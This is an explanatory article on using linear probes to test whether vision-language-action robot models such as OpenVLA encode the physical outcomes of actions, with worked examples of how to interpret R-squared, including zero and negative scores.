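# Linear probes as tests of whether robot models encode the physical outcomes of their actions, and how to read their R-squared

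## Robot models that map images and instructions to actions, and how linear probes read them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Most VLA models learn by imitation, from recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. This training doesn't require the network to predict the outcome of a movement, such as where a pushed bowl will stop or whether a dropped cup will break. A network could still learn some of this, since information about what is about to happen should help it predict what a careful demonstrator does next. To test whether it has, researchers fit linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a physical quantity from the numbers inside the network.

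### From images and words to movements

The name "vision-language-action model" comes from Google's RT-2 model of July 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on recordings of human operators steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 attempts at kitchen tasks over 17 months. Given a camera image and a request such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift", RT-2 produced a short string of numbers, which the robot converted into a gripper position, an angle and an opening width. RT-2 then received a new image and produced the next string.

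Several of the probing studies use OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that keeps this scheme. It divides a camera image into 256 patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how the model then converts the patch vectors into the format of word vectors and joins them to the words of the instruction. Each item in this sequence, whether a word or a piece of image, is called a token. The sequence passes through Llama 2, a transformer language model. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector using the tokens before it.

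OpenVLA outputs seven numbers for each step of the robot arm, which specify a shift in position, a rotation, and a gripper command. Because the underlying language model produces tokens, *OpenVLA* (2024) splits the usual range of each number into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model then generates seven of these tokens to move the arm one step.

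π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates its movements differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, attach a second, smaller set of weights to the vision-language transformer and call it the action expert. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in 10 steps into a chunk, a short sequence of future movements. To train it, they take a chunk A from a demonstration, mix it with noise ε in a random proportion τ,

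A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

and have the expert predict the difference between the noise and the real chunk. This method is flow matching. A network that can estimate that difference at every level of noise can also work its way from pure noise to a plausible movement.

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model with the same design. It has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert, and predicts actions in chunks of 50. The researchers trained only the action expert and left the vision-language part unchanged. In a model trained this way, probes of the vision-language layers mostly pick up what those layers learned earlier from images and text, because robot demonstrations did little to shape them.

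Probing requires access to a model's internals, so the studies use open models, which are not always the strongest. The newsletter Construction Physics calls π0.5 widely used but notes that its developer, Physical Intelligence, has more advanced models.

### Why the training loss contains no outcomes

Black and colleagues write down the objective that VLA models typically share. Over a dataset of demonstrations, training adjusts the network so as to maximise the average of

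log π(a | o, ℓ),

the log-probability that the network π gives to the demonstrator's action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. For OpenVLA this becomes an ordinary next-word loss, computed on the action tokens only. The team used 970,000 demonstrations and went through them 27 times. Performance on real robots kept rising until the network reproduced more than 95% of the demonstrators' action tokens.

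This loss depends on neither the next camera image nor the cup's later position. Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper left and the network gave the matching bin a probability of 0.6. The loss for that token is −log 0.6, about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 is on a bin that would nudge the cup by a millimetre or on one that would sweep it off the table.

π0.5 has a richer loss, with a term for text as well as one for movements. The text covers image captions, the locations of objects and subtasks such as "pick up the plate", so it pushes the network to describe the scene and plan within it. There is still no term for what a movement causes. The data lean the same way: for the last stage of training Black and colleagues kept only robot episodes that succeeded, so the network saw few mishaps there from which to learn what a mishap looks like.

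One exception is VLA-JEPA, among the seven VLA models that Xu (2026) compares in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*. It predicts internal encodings as well as actions, so a positive probe result on a model like this would be less surprising. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, describe OpenVLA as trained with policy-based reinforcement learning, because they count imitation as a special case of it. But OpenVLA's original training involved no reward or trial and error.

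### LIBERO, the usual test bed

Most of the probing studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. The three small suites vary where objects are, which objects appear, and the goal, respectively, and the large suite mixes all three kinds of variation. Later work mostly uses the three small suites plus ten longer tasks from the large one, 40 tasks in all. A task's goal is a list of statements the simulator can check, such as On(A, B) or Open(X), and an attempt ends in success when all of them are true.

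Simulation is convenient for probing because the simulator tracks the exact state of everything at every moment and can label any frame automatically. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls LIBERO the de facto standard for VLA models.

LIBERO also covers a narrow range of scenes, and scores on it are close to the ceiling. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 97.2%. Without extra training, the same model gets 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports sharper drops. On the suite that varies goals, X-VLA scored 85% or better under 11 of 22 fixed changes to the set-up and 0% under six others. Much of the performance on LIBERO may therefore come from having learned its particular scenes, and a probe that does well on LIBERO frames could be relying on the same regularity.

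LIBERO also simplifies the physics. Xu points out that it gives every object the same density, 100 kilograms per cubic metre, so an object's mass is proportional to its volume. A probe that seems to recover mass in LIBERO may have recovered size instead.

### Layers, hidden activations and pooling

The vectors that a network computes between input and output are its hidden activations. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, write the step from one layer to the next as

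z_(i+1) = z_i + f_i(z_i),

where z_i is a token's vector at layer i and f_i is whatever layer i computes. Each layer adds a correction to a running total. OpenVLA's language model has 32 such layers, which makes 33 sets of hidden activations if one counts the input to the first, with 4,096 numbers per token in each set.

The 256 image patches alone give more than a million numbers per layer for a single frame. Researchers usually reduce this by mean-pooling, or averaging the vectors over tokens, so that one frame at one layer becomes one list of 4,096 numbers. Molinari and colleagues mean-pool over the image patches.

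A small bowl that covers five patches contributes about 2% of the pooled average, so averaging may obscure information about the bowl unless later layers have spread it to other tokens. Xu instead averages each group of tokens separately: the words that name the object, each camera's patches, the robot's own state, and the action tokens. For models with an action expert, the action tokens come from the final refinement step. On average across Xu's seven models, the words naming the object gave the best predictions for 10 of 12 object properties, and the action tokens gave the worst for 8 of 12.

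### The linear probe

Call the pooled activations a. A linear probe predicts a target, the quantity of interest, as

prediction = w · a + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The researcher runs the robot model on many frames, records a and the true value of the target for each, and picks the w and b that make the squared errors as small as possible. The robot model itself stays frozen throughout. Only w and b change.

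Here is a toy case with two activations, where the target is the height of a cup above the table.

| Frame | a₁ | a₂ | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 10 |

The weights 10 and −5 with the constant 2 fit all three frames exactly. For frame 2, 10 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 + 2 = 6. This perfect fit is no evidence that the activations encode height, because a probe with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three heights, even random ones. Testing the probe requires a fourth frame that was not used in the fitting. If that frame's activations are 0.8 and 1.0, the probe predicts 5 cm. A true height of 5.5 cm would be encouraging, while a true height of 14 cm would mean that the probe had found no real relationship between the activations and height.

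A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit pure noise across about 4,000 frames, so only scores on held-out data count. For numerical targets the usual score is R-squared, which compares the probe's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the mean.

Papers often use one of three variants of the probe. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, which keeps them all small; *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses it to predict each component of a robot's action. Lasso regression, which Molinari and colleagues use, penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Logistic regression is for yes-or-no targets and converts w · a + b into a probability.

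Researchers use a simple linear probe because a large neural network could compute the cup's height itself from raw visual detail, so its success would not show that the robot model had done so. A linear formula can do little computation of its own. When it predicts the target well, either the robot model has already done most of the computation or the target was easy to get from the input.

### Where the method came from

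*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a way to monitor image classifiers, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 94% near the input to 31% in the last block.

Alain and Bengio say that improvement occurs because depth changes the form of the information and makes it easier for a linear formula to use. A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the image itself does. Likewise, a probe on a VLA model tests whether the network has put a quantity into a readily usable form, and the raw pixels may well determine that quantity already.

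They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Part of a probe's success can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing, so a score means little without a baseline.

Probing moved from classes of images to the state of a world with a study of Othello, a board game in which black and white discs flip colour during play. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then trained probes to decode from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, only modestly better than the same probes on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes got the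 error down to 1.7%. The difference suggested that the transformer stored the board in a nonlinear form.

That conclusion was wrong, or at least incomplete. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Both teams also edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to match. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game. When a linear probe fails on a robot model, the information may likewise be missing, or the researcher may have chosen labels that don't fit how the model encodes it.

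### An early probe of a robot model

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, applied the method to OpenVLA. They used a version adapted to LIBERO's ten spatial tasks, which all involve picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate, and collected five successful episodes of each task. At every frame, detector code recorded which of 236 statements were true, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the bowl is grasped". They fitted two logistic probes to each of the 33 sets of hidden activations, one for statements about objects and one for statements about the robot's action, and held out whole episodes for testing.

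Probe accuracy was above 90% at most layers but clearly lower at the input to the first layer. Facts about objects did not appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, though the researchers had expected them to.

The 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, but they didn't balance the rest. A statement that is true in 3% of frames would be kept, and always answering "no" would be 97% accurate on it. They also acknowledge that, apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in every task, and that the destination is always the plate. Most relations between objects therefore hardly vary, which makes them easy to predict.

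Lu and colleagues also deliberately paired the activations at each moment with the labels for that same moment. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) class this as static probing in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. It tests whether "grasped" can be decoded while the bowl is in the gripper and in view of the camera, but not whether the activations contain any information about where the bowl will be after the next movement.

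## What it means to encode the outcome of an action

Suppose a robot is holding a 0.3 kg ceramic mug 0.8 m above a hard floor. If the gripper opens, the mug falls for about 0.4 seconds and lands at √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.8), or about 4.0 metres per second. Its energy on landing is m·g·h = 0.3 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 2.4 joules. Whether a real mug breaks also depends on the floor and on which part of the mug lands first, but this example assumes that it breaks when m·g·h exceeds a threshold E. If E is 1 joule, a value chosen for illustration, this mug breaks when dropped from above 1/(0.3 × 9.81), or about 0.34 m.

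A probe could decode at least six things in this scene, and a good score on one implies little about the others.

### Six possible targets

Let x_t denote the physical state of the scene at step t. The quantity ψ(x) is any number that can be computed from a state x, such as the mug's height, or 1 if the mug is broken and 0 if not. The policy π is the rule by which the robot model picks its actions.

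| Target | Definition | For the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | ψ(x_t) | The mug is 0.8 m above the floor |
| Object property | A trait of the object that stays the same throughout the attempt | The mug is fragile |
| Upcoming action | The action that π outputs at step t | The gripper will open |
| Outcome under the policy | ψ(x_(t+K)), when π picks every action from step t on | The mug will be in pieces half a second from now |
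| Outcome of a candidate action | ψ(F_u(x_t)), where F_u(x) is the state that results if the robot carries out the action sequence u from state x | The mug would break if the gripper opened now |
| Task success | One label per attempt: whether the final state meets the goal | The mug ends up on the shelf |

An object's properties can affect an outcome, but they are not outcomes themselves. A fragile mug standing on a table isn't about to break. Property labels also may not describe the particular object in view. Xu got fragility labels by giving GPT-4.1 the names of two objects and asking which is more fragile, so a cracked mug gets the same label as any other mug.

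The activations must encode the upcoming action in some form, because the network computes the action from them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* decodes this action. A probe trained to predict an outcome can instead rely on the action. For example, if mugs in the data break exactly when the gripper opens, a probe that detects only whether the gripper will open will predict breakage perfectly.

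The outcome under the policy depends heavily on K, the number of steps ahead. LIBERO runs at 20 steps per second, so the mug has fallen about a centimetre one step after its release and is on the floor after ten. The general value function is a standard format for such predictions in reinforcement learning. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) explains that it specifies a signal to predict, a discount for later values, and the policy that the prediction assumes, so changing the policy changes the prediction.

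Task success is a coarser target. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) label each frame t of a successful attempt of length T with 0.99^(T−1−t), and each frame of a failed attempt with 0. The last frame of a success gets 1 and a frame 100 steps earlier gets about 0.37, so the label combines whether the robot succeeds with how soon. They point out that a probe could partly predict these labels from the task, since some tasks are easier, or from the time elapsed. Success also needn't depend on the mug's condition, since a goal such as On(mug, plate) can be met even if the mug is chipped.

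### The transition function

A transition function has the form

next state = f(state, action).

Of the six targets, only the outcome of a candidate action has this form, because it is the only one that lets us hold the state fixed and vary the action. From the same starting state, opening the gripper breaks the mug, while keeping it closed doesn't. Lowering the mug to 0.2 m before letting go doesn't break it either, because it lands with only 0.6 J of kinetic energy.

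For the outcome under the policy, the policy has already filled in the action:

next state = f(state, π(state)) = g(state).

The function g takes only the state as input. If the policy keeps the gripper closed in this state, g outputs "intact", whatever would happen if the gripper opened. So we can't recover f from g, although we can compute g from f and π.

A paper's wording can obscure whether it studies the outcome of a chosen action or the outcome under a policy. Molinari and colleagues look for what they call a state transition function, which maps a_t to the change in the scene K steps later. But their a_t stands for the network's activations, not for an action that the researcher can choose. Their theory also concerns a scene that evolves under one fixed policy, so their target is an outcome under that policy.

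Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that if a predictor ignores the action, its error can't fall below the mutual information between action and outcome, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about what follows. For the mug, suppose two actions, opening the gripper and keeping it closed, are tested equally often. The best prediction that ignores the action is a 50% chance of breaking, with an average error of one bit. If such a predictor learned from a policy that keeps the gripper closed 99% of the time, it would put the chance at 1%, and its average error would be about 3.3 bits. A model with the right f has an error of zero.

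### What recordings of careful robots leave out

If the robot never drops anything, every frame has the label "intact", and a probe with all its weights at zero and a constant answer is always right. Because the label never varies, we can't learn anything about the network from the probe.

The missing drops also limit what the network could have learned from its demonstrations. A robot that always sets mugs down gently would produce identical recordings in a world where mugs break when dropped from above 0.34 m and in one where they are unbreakable. Yu proves more generally that recordings don't determine the effect of an action that nobody took. Gentle demonstrations therefore can't have taught a VLA model that mugs break, though it may have learned this from the images and text it saw before any robot data.

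Including some drops in the data may not be enough. Suppose the demonstrators can feel which mugs are plastic and drop only those, but the camera can't tell plastic from ceramic. Every dropped mug in the recordings survives, even though a ceramic one would break. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) derives that, in a given situation, what follows an action in the data matches what would follow if one imposed the action, provided that the recorded history includes everything that influenced the choice and that the action sometimes occurs in that situation.

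A probe's score can be misleading even when the dataset contains many breakages. If half the objects are ceramic and half are steel, and every ceramic object breaks when dropped but no steel object does, a probe that reads only the material scores 100%. The same probe would predict that a ceramic mug breaks when dropped from 2 cm, though the mug lands with 0.06 J and survives. Its perfect score is not evidence that the network predicts outcomes, because the probe uses neither the height nor the action. Only data in which material doesn't determine the outcome could reveal this.

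This shortcut is available in real models. Xu used the activations for the word that names the object and decoded material 0.37 above chance, but fragility and mass only 0.19 above chance. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the fragility and mass probes choose between two objects and can score at most 0.5 above chance, while the material probe chooses among several classes and can score further above chance. Still, material was among the easiest properties to decode and fragility among the hardest.

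Language models show the same effect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) probes text classifiers that don't use a certain concept. When the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task, probe accuracy was about 50%, the correct result for an absent concept. When the researchers made the concept correlate with the task in the data, probe accuracy rose, although the concept was still absent. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also finds that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations.

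### Is the breaking rule linear?

Taking logarithms turns the rule m·g·h > E into

log m + log h − log E + log g > 0.

This is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a linear probe can represent it exactly if the activations contain log m, log h and log E.

No weighted sum of m, h and E themselves can predict whether an object breaks, even if E is always 1 J. A 0.1 kg cup that falls from 0.9 m and a 0.9 kg jug that falls from 0.1 m both land with about 0.88 J and survive. A 0.5 kg pot that falls from 0.5 m lands with 2.45 J and breaks. But the pot is exactly halfway between the cup and the jug in mass and height, so its weighted sum is halfway between theirs. Any cut-off that classes the cup and the jug as surviving must therefore class the pot as surviving too.

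So a linear probe for breakage can fail on a network that accurately encodes mass and height, if it encodes them in kilograms and metres rather than as logarithms. The probe can also succeed on a network that doesn't represent breakage. If log m, log h and log E lie along separate directions in the activations, the probe can do the addition itself, and the network may never have combined them. If all the drops are from between 0.7 and 0.9 m, the curved boundary is nearly straight, so it makes little difference whether the network encodes the raw values or their logarithms.

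### A formal version of the candidate-action target

Jeong and colleagues work out what it would mean for a future quantity to be linearly decodable under a candidate action. They describe the physical scene by the equation

rate of change of x = f_0(x) + f_1(x)·u_1 + … + f_n(x)·u_n,

where f_0 is what the scene does on its own, such as falling, and the other terms are the effects of the robot's n commands u_1 to u_n. A quantity ψ admits linear probing if

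ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ(u)

for every state x and every permitted action sequence u. Here λ(x) is the list of activations and γ(u) is a list of weights. An ordinary probe has one fixed list of weights, but here each action sequence gets its own.

The mug gives a small example. Let the gripper pull upward on it with a force u for H seconds, and let ψ be the mug's upward velocity afterwards. By Newton's second law this is v − gH + (1/m) × (total of u over time), which splits into

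λ = (v, −g, 1/m) and γ = (1, H, total of u).

An upward force of 3.5 newtons applied for 0.1 seconds gives an impulse of 0.35 newton-seconds. Starting from rest, the 0.3 kg mug is rising at 0.19 m/s after this action, while a 0.6 kg mug is falling at 0.40 m/s. The weights γ are the same for both mugs, and only λ differs. The activations also need to contain 1/m rather than m, where m is the mug's mass.

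Their existence theorem extends this to more complicated motion. For any finite list of quantities and any tolerance, there are a finite list λ(x) and a rule for computing γ(u) that together predict all of the quantities to within that tolerance. This holds over a bounded region of states and for all permitted action sequences. The proof expands the future value in a series, much like a Taylor series, and cuts it off once the remainder is small enough. Each term is the product of a number that depends only on the state, which goes into λ, and a number that depends only on the actions, which goes into γ. The action numbers make up the signature of the action sequence. They include the total of each command and, at higher levels, totals that depend on the order of the commands, such as turning before driving forward. With seven commands, stopping at the second level takes 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 numbers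 per quantity.

The theorem requires bounded commands, a time horizon short enough for the series to converge, and dynamics and quantities that are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It covers the mug's velocity during a smooth pull, but not whether the mug breaks, because the mug's motion changes abruptly when it hits the floor and "broken" jumps from 0 to 1.

The λ in the proof comes from differentiating the equations of motion, which involves no network, camera or training data. The theorem would still be true if every VLA model had random weights. Jeong and colleagues explicitly don't assume that a trained model's activations match their construction. To connect the two, they conjecture that the relevant physical information is accessible from a VLA model's internal representation.

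That conjecture can fail. In one of Xu's simulated tasks, a milk carton weighs 31.7 g by default and 308.9 g when full, and filling it doesn't change any pixels. Before the robot touches the carton, a model that receives only the images and the same instruction has identical activations in both cases. If the outcome depends on mass, no probe of those activations can predict it correctly for both weights.

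### The test on a trained model

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a trained model has such a representation using OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight steps of movement at once. They used a single LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they executed 32 candidate movements, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one. The candidates were the model's own output and 31 small variations of it. This provides data on several actions tried from the same state, which ordinary recordings lack.

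A probe for the present state decoded the mugs' current heights with R-squared values of 0.96 and 0.97. When its output was used to predict the heights after the candidate movement, the values fell to 0.64 and 0.62. Adding a term for the candidate movement's effect raised them to 0.95 and 0.96.

They also predicted the change in each mug's position along each axis, on held-out episodes.

| Probe for the change in mug position | R-squared |
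|---|---|
| Ignores the candidate movement | 0.66–0.91 |
| Gives a movement the same effect in every state | 0.80–0.95 |
| Lets the effect depend on the activations | 0.90–0.98 |

The high scores in the top row are less surprising given that all 32 candidates stay close to the movement the model would have made anyway, which it computes from these same activations. The evidence about candidate actions is therefore the improvement from the middle row to the bottom row. The increase in R-squared is modest, between 0.03 and 0.10, but it removes between a third and three fifths of the remaining squared error.

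The team then shifted the activations just before the model computes its movement, in a direction derived from the candidate-action probe and from the way the model turns activations into movements. The chosen quantity rose steadily at 138 of 140 held-out states, typically by about 9 to 13 mm over the range of shifts they tried. Shifting along the present-state probe's direction for mug height was meant to raise the mugs but lowered them slightly. The candidate-action probe is therefore accurate enough for choosing small changes in movement, at least in this one task.

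It's less clear how much of the prediction comes from the network itself. The probe receives the candidate movement from outside and learns from simulated outcomes how to combine it with the activations. Knowing whether the mug is currently in the gripper would help the probe a lot, because a grasped mug moves with the gripper and an ungrasped one mostly stays put. A probe that multiplies "grasped" by the gripper's movement would beat one that gives a movement the same effect in every state, even if the network hadn't computed any consequence of the movement. Jeong and colleagues didn't fit the same probe to plain image features, which may well reveal the grasp too.

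## How R-squared is calculated, and what zero and negative scores mean

Jeong and colleagues' probes had R-squared values between 0.62 and 0.98, but a probe can also score 0, −4 or −155. The name makes negative scores easy to misread, because the square of a real number can't be negative. On held-out data, R-squared compares two sums of squared errors and usually isn't the square of another quantity, so it can fall below zero.

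For a set of scored frames with true values y_i and predictions p_i,

R² = 1 − SS_res / SS_tot,

where SS_res is the sum of (y_i − p_i)² and SS_tot is the sum of (y_i − ȳ)². Here ȳ is the mean of the true values, so SS_tot is the squared error from guessing ȳ for every frame. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe with the same squared error as this constant guess scores 0, and one with a larger squared error scores below 0, with no lower limit. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in a popular Python library for machine learning, uses this definition.

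Suppose a mug's height in four held-out frames is 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm. The mean is 13 cm, so SS_tot is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20.

| Predicted heights (cm) | SS_res | R² | Correlation with true heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 20 | 0 | undefined |
| 15, 17, 19, 21 | 100 | −4 | 1 |
| 16, 14, 12, 10 | 80 | −3 | −1 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 216 | −9.8 | undefined |

The probe in the second row follows the mug perfectly but puts it 5 cm too high each time. It scores worse than the probe in the third row, which has the movement exactly backwards. The worst-scoring probe learned nothing and always outputs 20, the mean height in its training data. It scores −9.8 only because the mugs in the training data were higher up.

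### Why least squares can't score below zero on its own fitting data

Fitting a least-squares probe means finding the weights w and intercept b that minimise the squared error on the fitting data. Setting w = 0 and b = ȳ gives the constant guess, whose squared error is SS_tot. The fitted probe's error can't be larger than this, so SS_res ≤ SS_tot and R² ≥ 0 on that data.

Ridge and lasso regression have the same guarantee if the penalty applies only to w. The constant guess then has no penalty, so the chosen probe's squared error plus its penalty is at most SS_tot. Since the penalty is never negative, the squared error alone is also at most SS_tot.

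The guarantee doesn't hold on held-out data, because w and b minimise the error on different frames. The constant guess also has an unfair advantage, because ȳ is the mean of the held-out values, which is unknown when the probe is fitted. ȳ is the best possible constant for those frames, and any other constant c scores −((c − ȳ)/s_y)², where s_y is the standard deviation of the true values. So a probe that has learned nothing and outputs its training mean will nearly always score a little below zero, even if the training and test frames come from the same source. With 100 independent frames in each set, it would score about −0.02 on average.

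The guarantee also fails without an intercept, even on the fitting data. Suppose a single activation has the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the four mug frames, and the true height in centimetres is exactly the activation plus 13. A probe without an intercept can only multiply the activation by a weight, and the best weight is 1. It predicts −3, −1, 1 and 3 cm, misses every height by 13 cm, and has an R-squared of −32.8. This can happen if a researcher centres the activations on zero, forgets to centre the target, and fits the probe without an intercept.

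### Splitting the score into association, scale and offset

The mug examples went wrong in different ways, and some algebra separates them. Let p̄ be the mean prediction, s_p the standard deviation of the predictions, and r the correlation between predictions and true values. Each error splits into a shared part and an individual part:

p_i − y_i = (p̄ − ȳ) + [(p_i − p̄) − (y_i − ȳ)].

Now square this and average over the frames. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero, which leaves

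mean squared error = (p̄ − ȳ)² + s_p² + s_y² − 2·r·s_p·s_y.

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves an equivalent formula in the same way. SS_tot divided by the number of frames is s_y², so dividing the mean squared error by s_y² and subtracting the result from 1 gives R². After completing the square,

R² = r² − (r − s_p/s_y)² − ((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)².

Weather forecasters know this as Murphy's decomposition. climpred, a Python package for scoring climate forecasts, calls the quantity squared in the first subtracted term the conditional bias and p̄ − ȳ the unconditional bias. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires forecasting centres to provide information on all three terms along with the overall score.

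The r² term measures association, meaning how well the predictions rise and fall with the truth. The next term is a penalty for wrong scale, when the predictions vary too much or too little. The last term is a penalty for wrong offset, when they are too high or too low on average. Take a probe with a correlation of 0.6, predictions that vary 1.5 times as much as the true values, and an offset of half a standard deviation. Its score is

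0.36 − 0.81 − 0.25 = −0.70.

Removing the offset would raise this R-squared to −0.45, and then shrinking the predictions until they vary 0.6 times as much as the true values would raise it to 0.36. Neither step requires new information about individual frames.

The best spread in this example is smaller than the true spread because an uncertain predictor does better by staying near the mean. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, derives that when r is positive, squared error is lowest when the predictions' spread is r times the true one. A score of zero doesn't always indicate a useless probe, since predictions with a correlation of 0.5 and exactly the right mean and spread score 0.25 − 0.25 − 0 = 0.

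*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem, from a study that predicted the sociability of 620 people from records of their smartphone use. With 100 predictors, ordinary least squares had an R-squared of −0.171 on held-out people, although its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the true values. If the predictions were about right on average, the decomposition implies that their spread was about 0.72 of the true spread, three times the value that would have given the highest R-squared. Ridge regression, whose smaller weights reduce the spread, had an R-squared of 0.079 with the same predictors and a correlation of 0.28.

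Reporting r² instead would hide errors in the predictions' scale and offset. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, advise treating correlation as a measure of potential skill, the skill that forecasts would have if their scale and offset were corrected. They warn that badly biased forecasts can look skilful by this measure. Squaring also removes the sign, so the reversed mug predictions would get a perfect r² of 1. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* ignores the offset but still penalises a wrong scale, so it would give the predictions that were 5 cm too high a score of 1 rather than −4.

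Probe results are most informative when they include both R² and r, with the sign of r. A high r with a negative R² suggests that the activations contain something related to the target, but that this probe doesn't transfer to the test frames without correction. Any correction for scale and offset should be fitted on frames that aren't used for the final score.

### Where negative scores come from

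Overfitting is a common cause. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculate the exact expected error of least squares when the features are independent and Gaussian. If the target is pure noise, so that there is nothing to find, their result implies a held-out R² of about

−d / (n − d − 1)

for d features and n training examples, as long as n is at least d + 2. With 100 features and 300 examples this is −100/199, or about −0.50. The probe fits accidental patterns in the training examples and then applies them to new ones, which adds error to predictions that would have been better left constant.

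Their theorem also covers the case of more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues analyse the fit with the smallest weights. For pure noise, the expected score is about −n/(d − n − 1). The two formulas give the following scores for a probe that reads 4,096 activations, as with OpenVLA.

| Training examples | Approximate R² on pure noise |
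|---|---|
| 300 | −0.08 |
| 2,000 | −0.95 |
| 4,000 | −42 |
| 5,000 | −4.5 |
| 8,000 | −1.0 |
| 50,000 | −0.09 |

So adding data can make the score much worse before it gets better. Near 4,096 examples, the probe has just enough weights to match every training value exactly, but those weights usually have to be very large. Belkin and colleagues note that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. The table is only a rough guide, because real activations are neither independent nor Gaussian, and neighbouring frames of a rollout are nearly identical. It does show that fitting alone can produce a score of −42.

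Overfitting also hides information that is there. Suppose that 100 activations linearly account for a quarter of the target's variance. With 300 training examples, the same theorem gives an expected score of

1 − 0.75 × 299/199 = −0.13.

The activations would have to explain about a third of the variance for ordinary least squares to be expected to reach an R-squared of zero. Tipton finds that this threshold is higher when a few examples lie far from the others, because those examples influence the weights disproportionately. In the smartphone data, the 100 predictors would have needed to explain 36% of the variance in the population, but the estimated share they explain is only 7% to 20% (95% confidence interval). A transformation that pulled in the extreme values lowered the threshold to 17%. With 600 predictors, least squares had an R-squared of −155 and ridge regression had one of 0.051.

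A shift between training and test objects can cause a negative score even without overfitting, as the constant guess of 20 cm shows. A probe fitted on tall mugs could easily make the same mistake and place every short mug too high. Whether its score is negative depends on the baseline. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R-squared as a comparison with a simpler predictor that always outputs the mean of the training data, here 20 cm. That predictor's squared error on the four mug frames is 216, so the constant guess of 20 scores 0 instead of −9.8, and the predictions that were 5 cm too high score 1 − 100/216 = 0.54 instead of −4.

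The training mean seems the fairer baseline for judging whether the probe has learned anything, because it uses only information available before the test. The test mean is the harder standard, and most code uses it by default through scikit-learn. A paper that tests probes on new objects should state which baseline it uses, because if the mean outcome shifts between training and test, the same predictions can score 0.54 against the training mean and −4 against the test mean.

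Low variance in the test targets can also make R² negative. If a probe misses each of the four mug heights by 1 cm, SS_res is 4 and R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If the true heights were instead 12.5, 12.5, 13.5 and 13.5 cm, the same 1 cm misses would still give an SS_res of 4, but SS_tot would be 1 and R² would be −3. In many robot recordings, most objects stand still most of the time, so a target such as "how far the bowl moves in the next step" may have hardly any variance. For the same reason, one can't compare R² between two datasets without checking how much the target varies in each.

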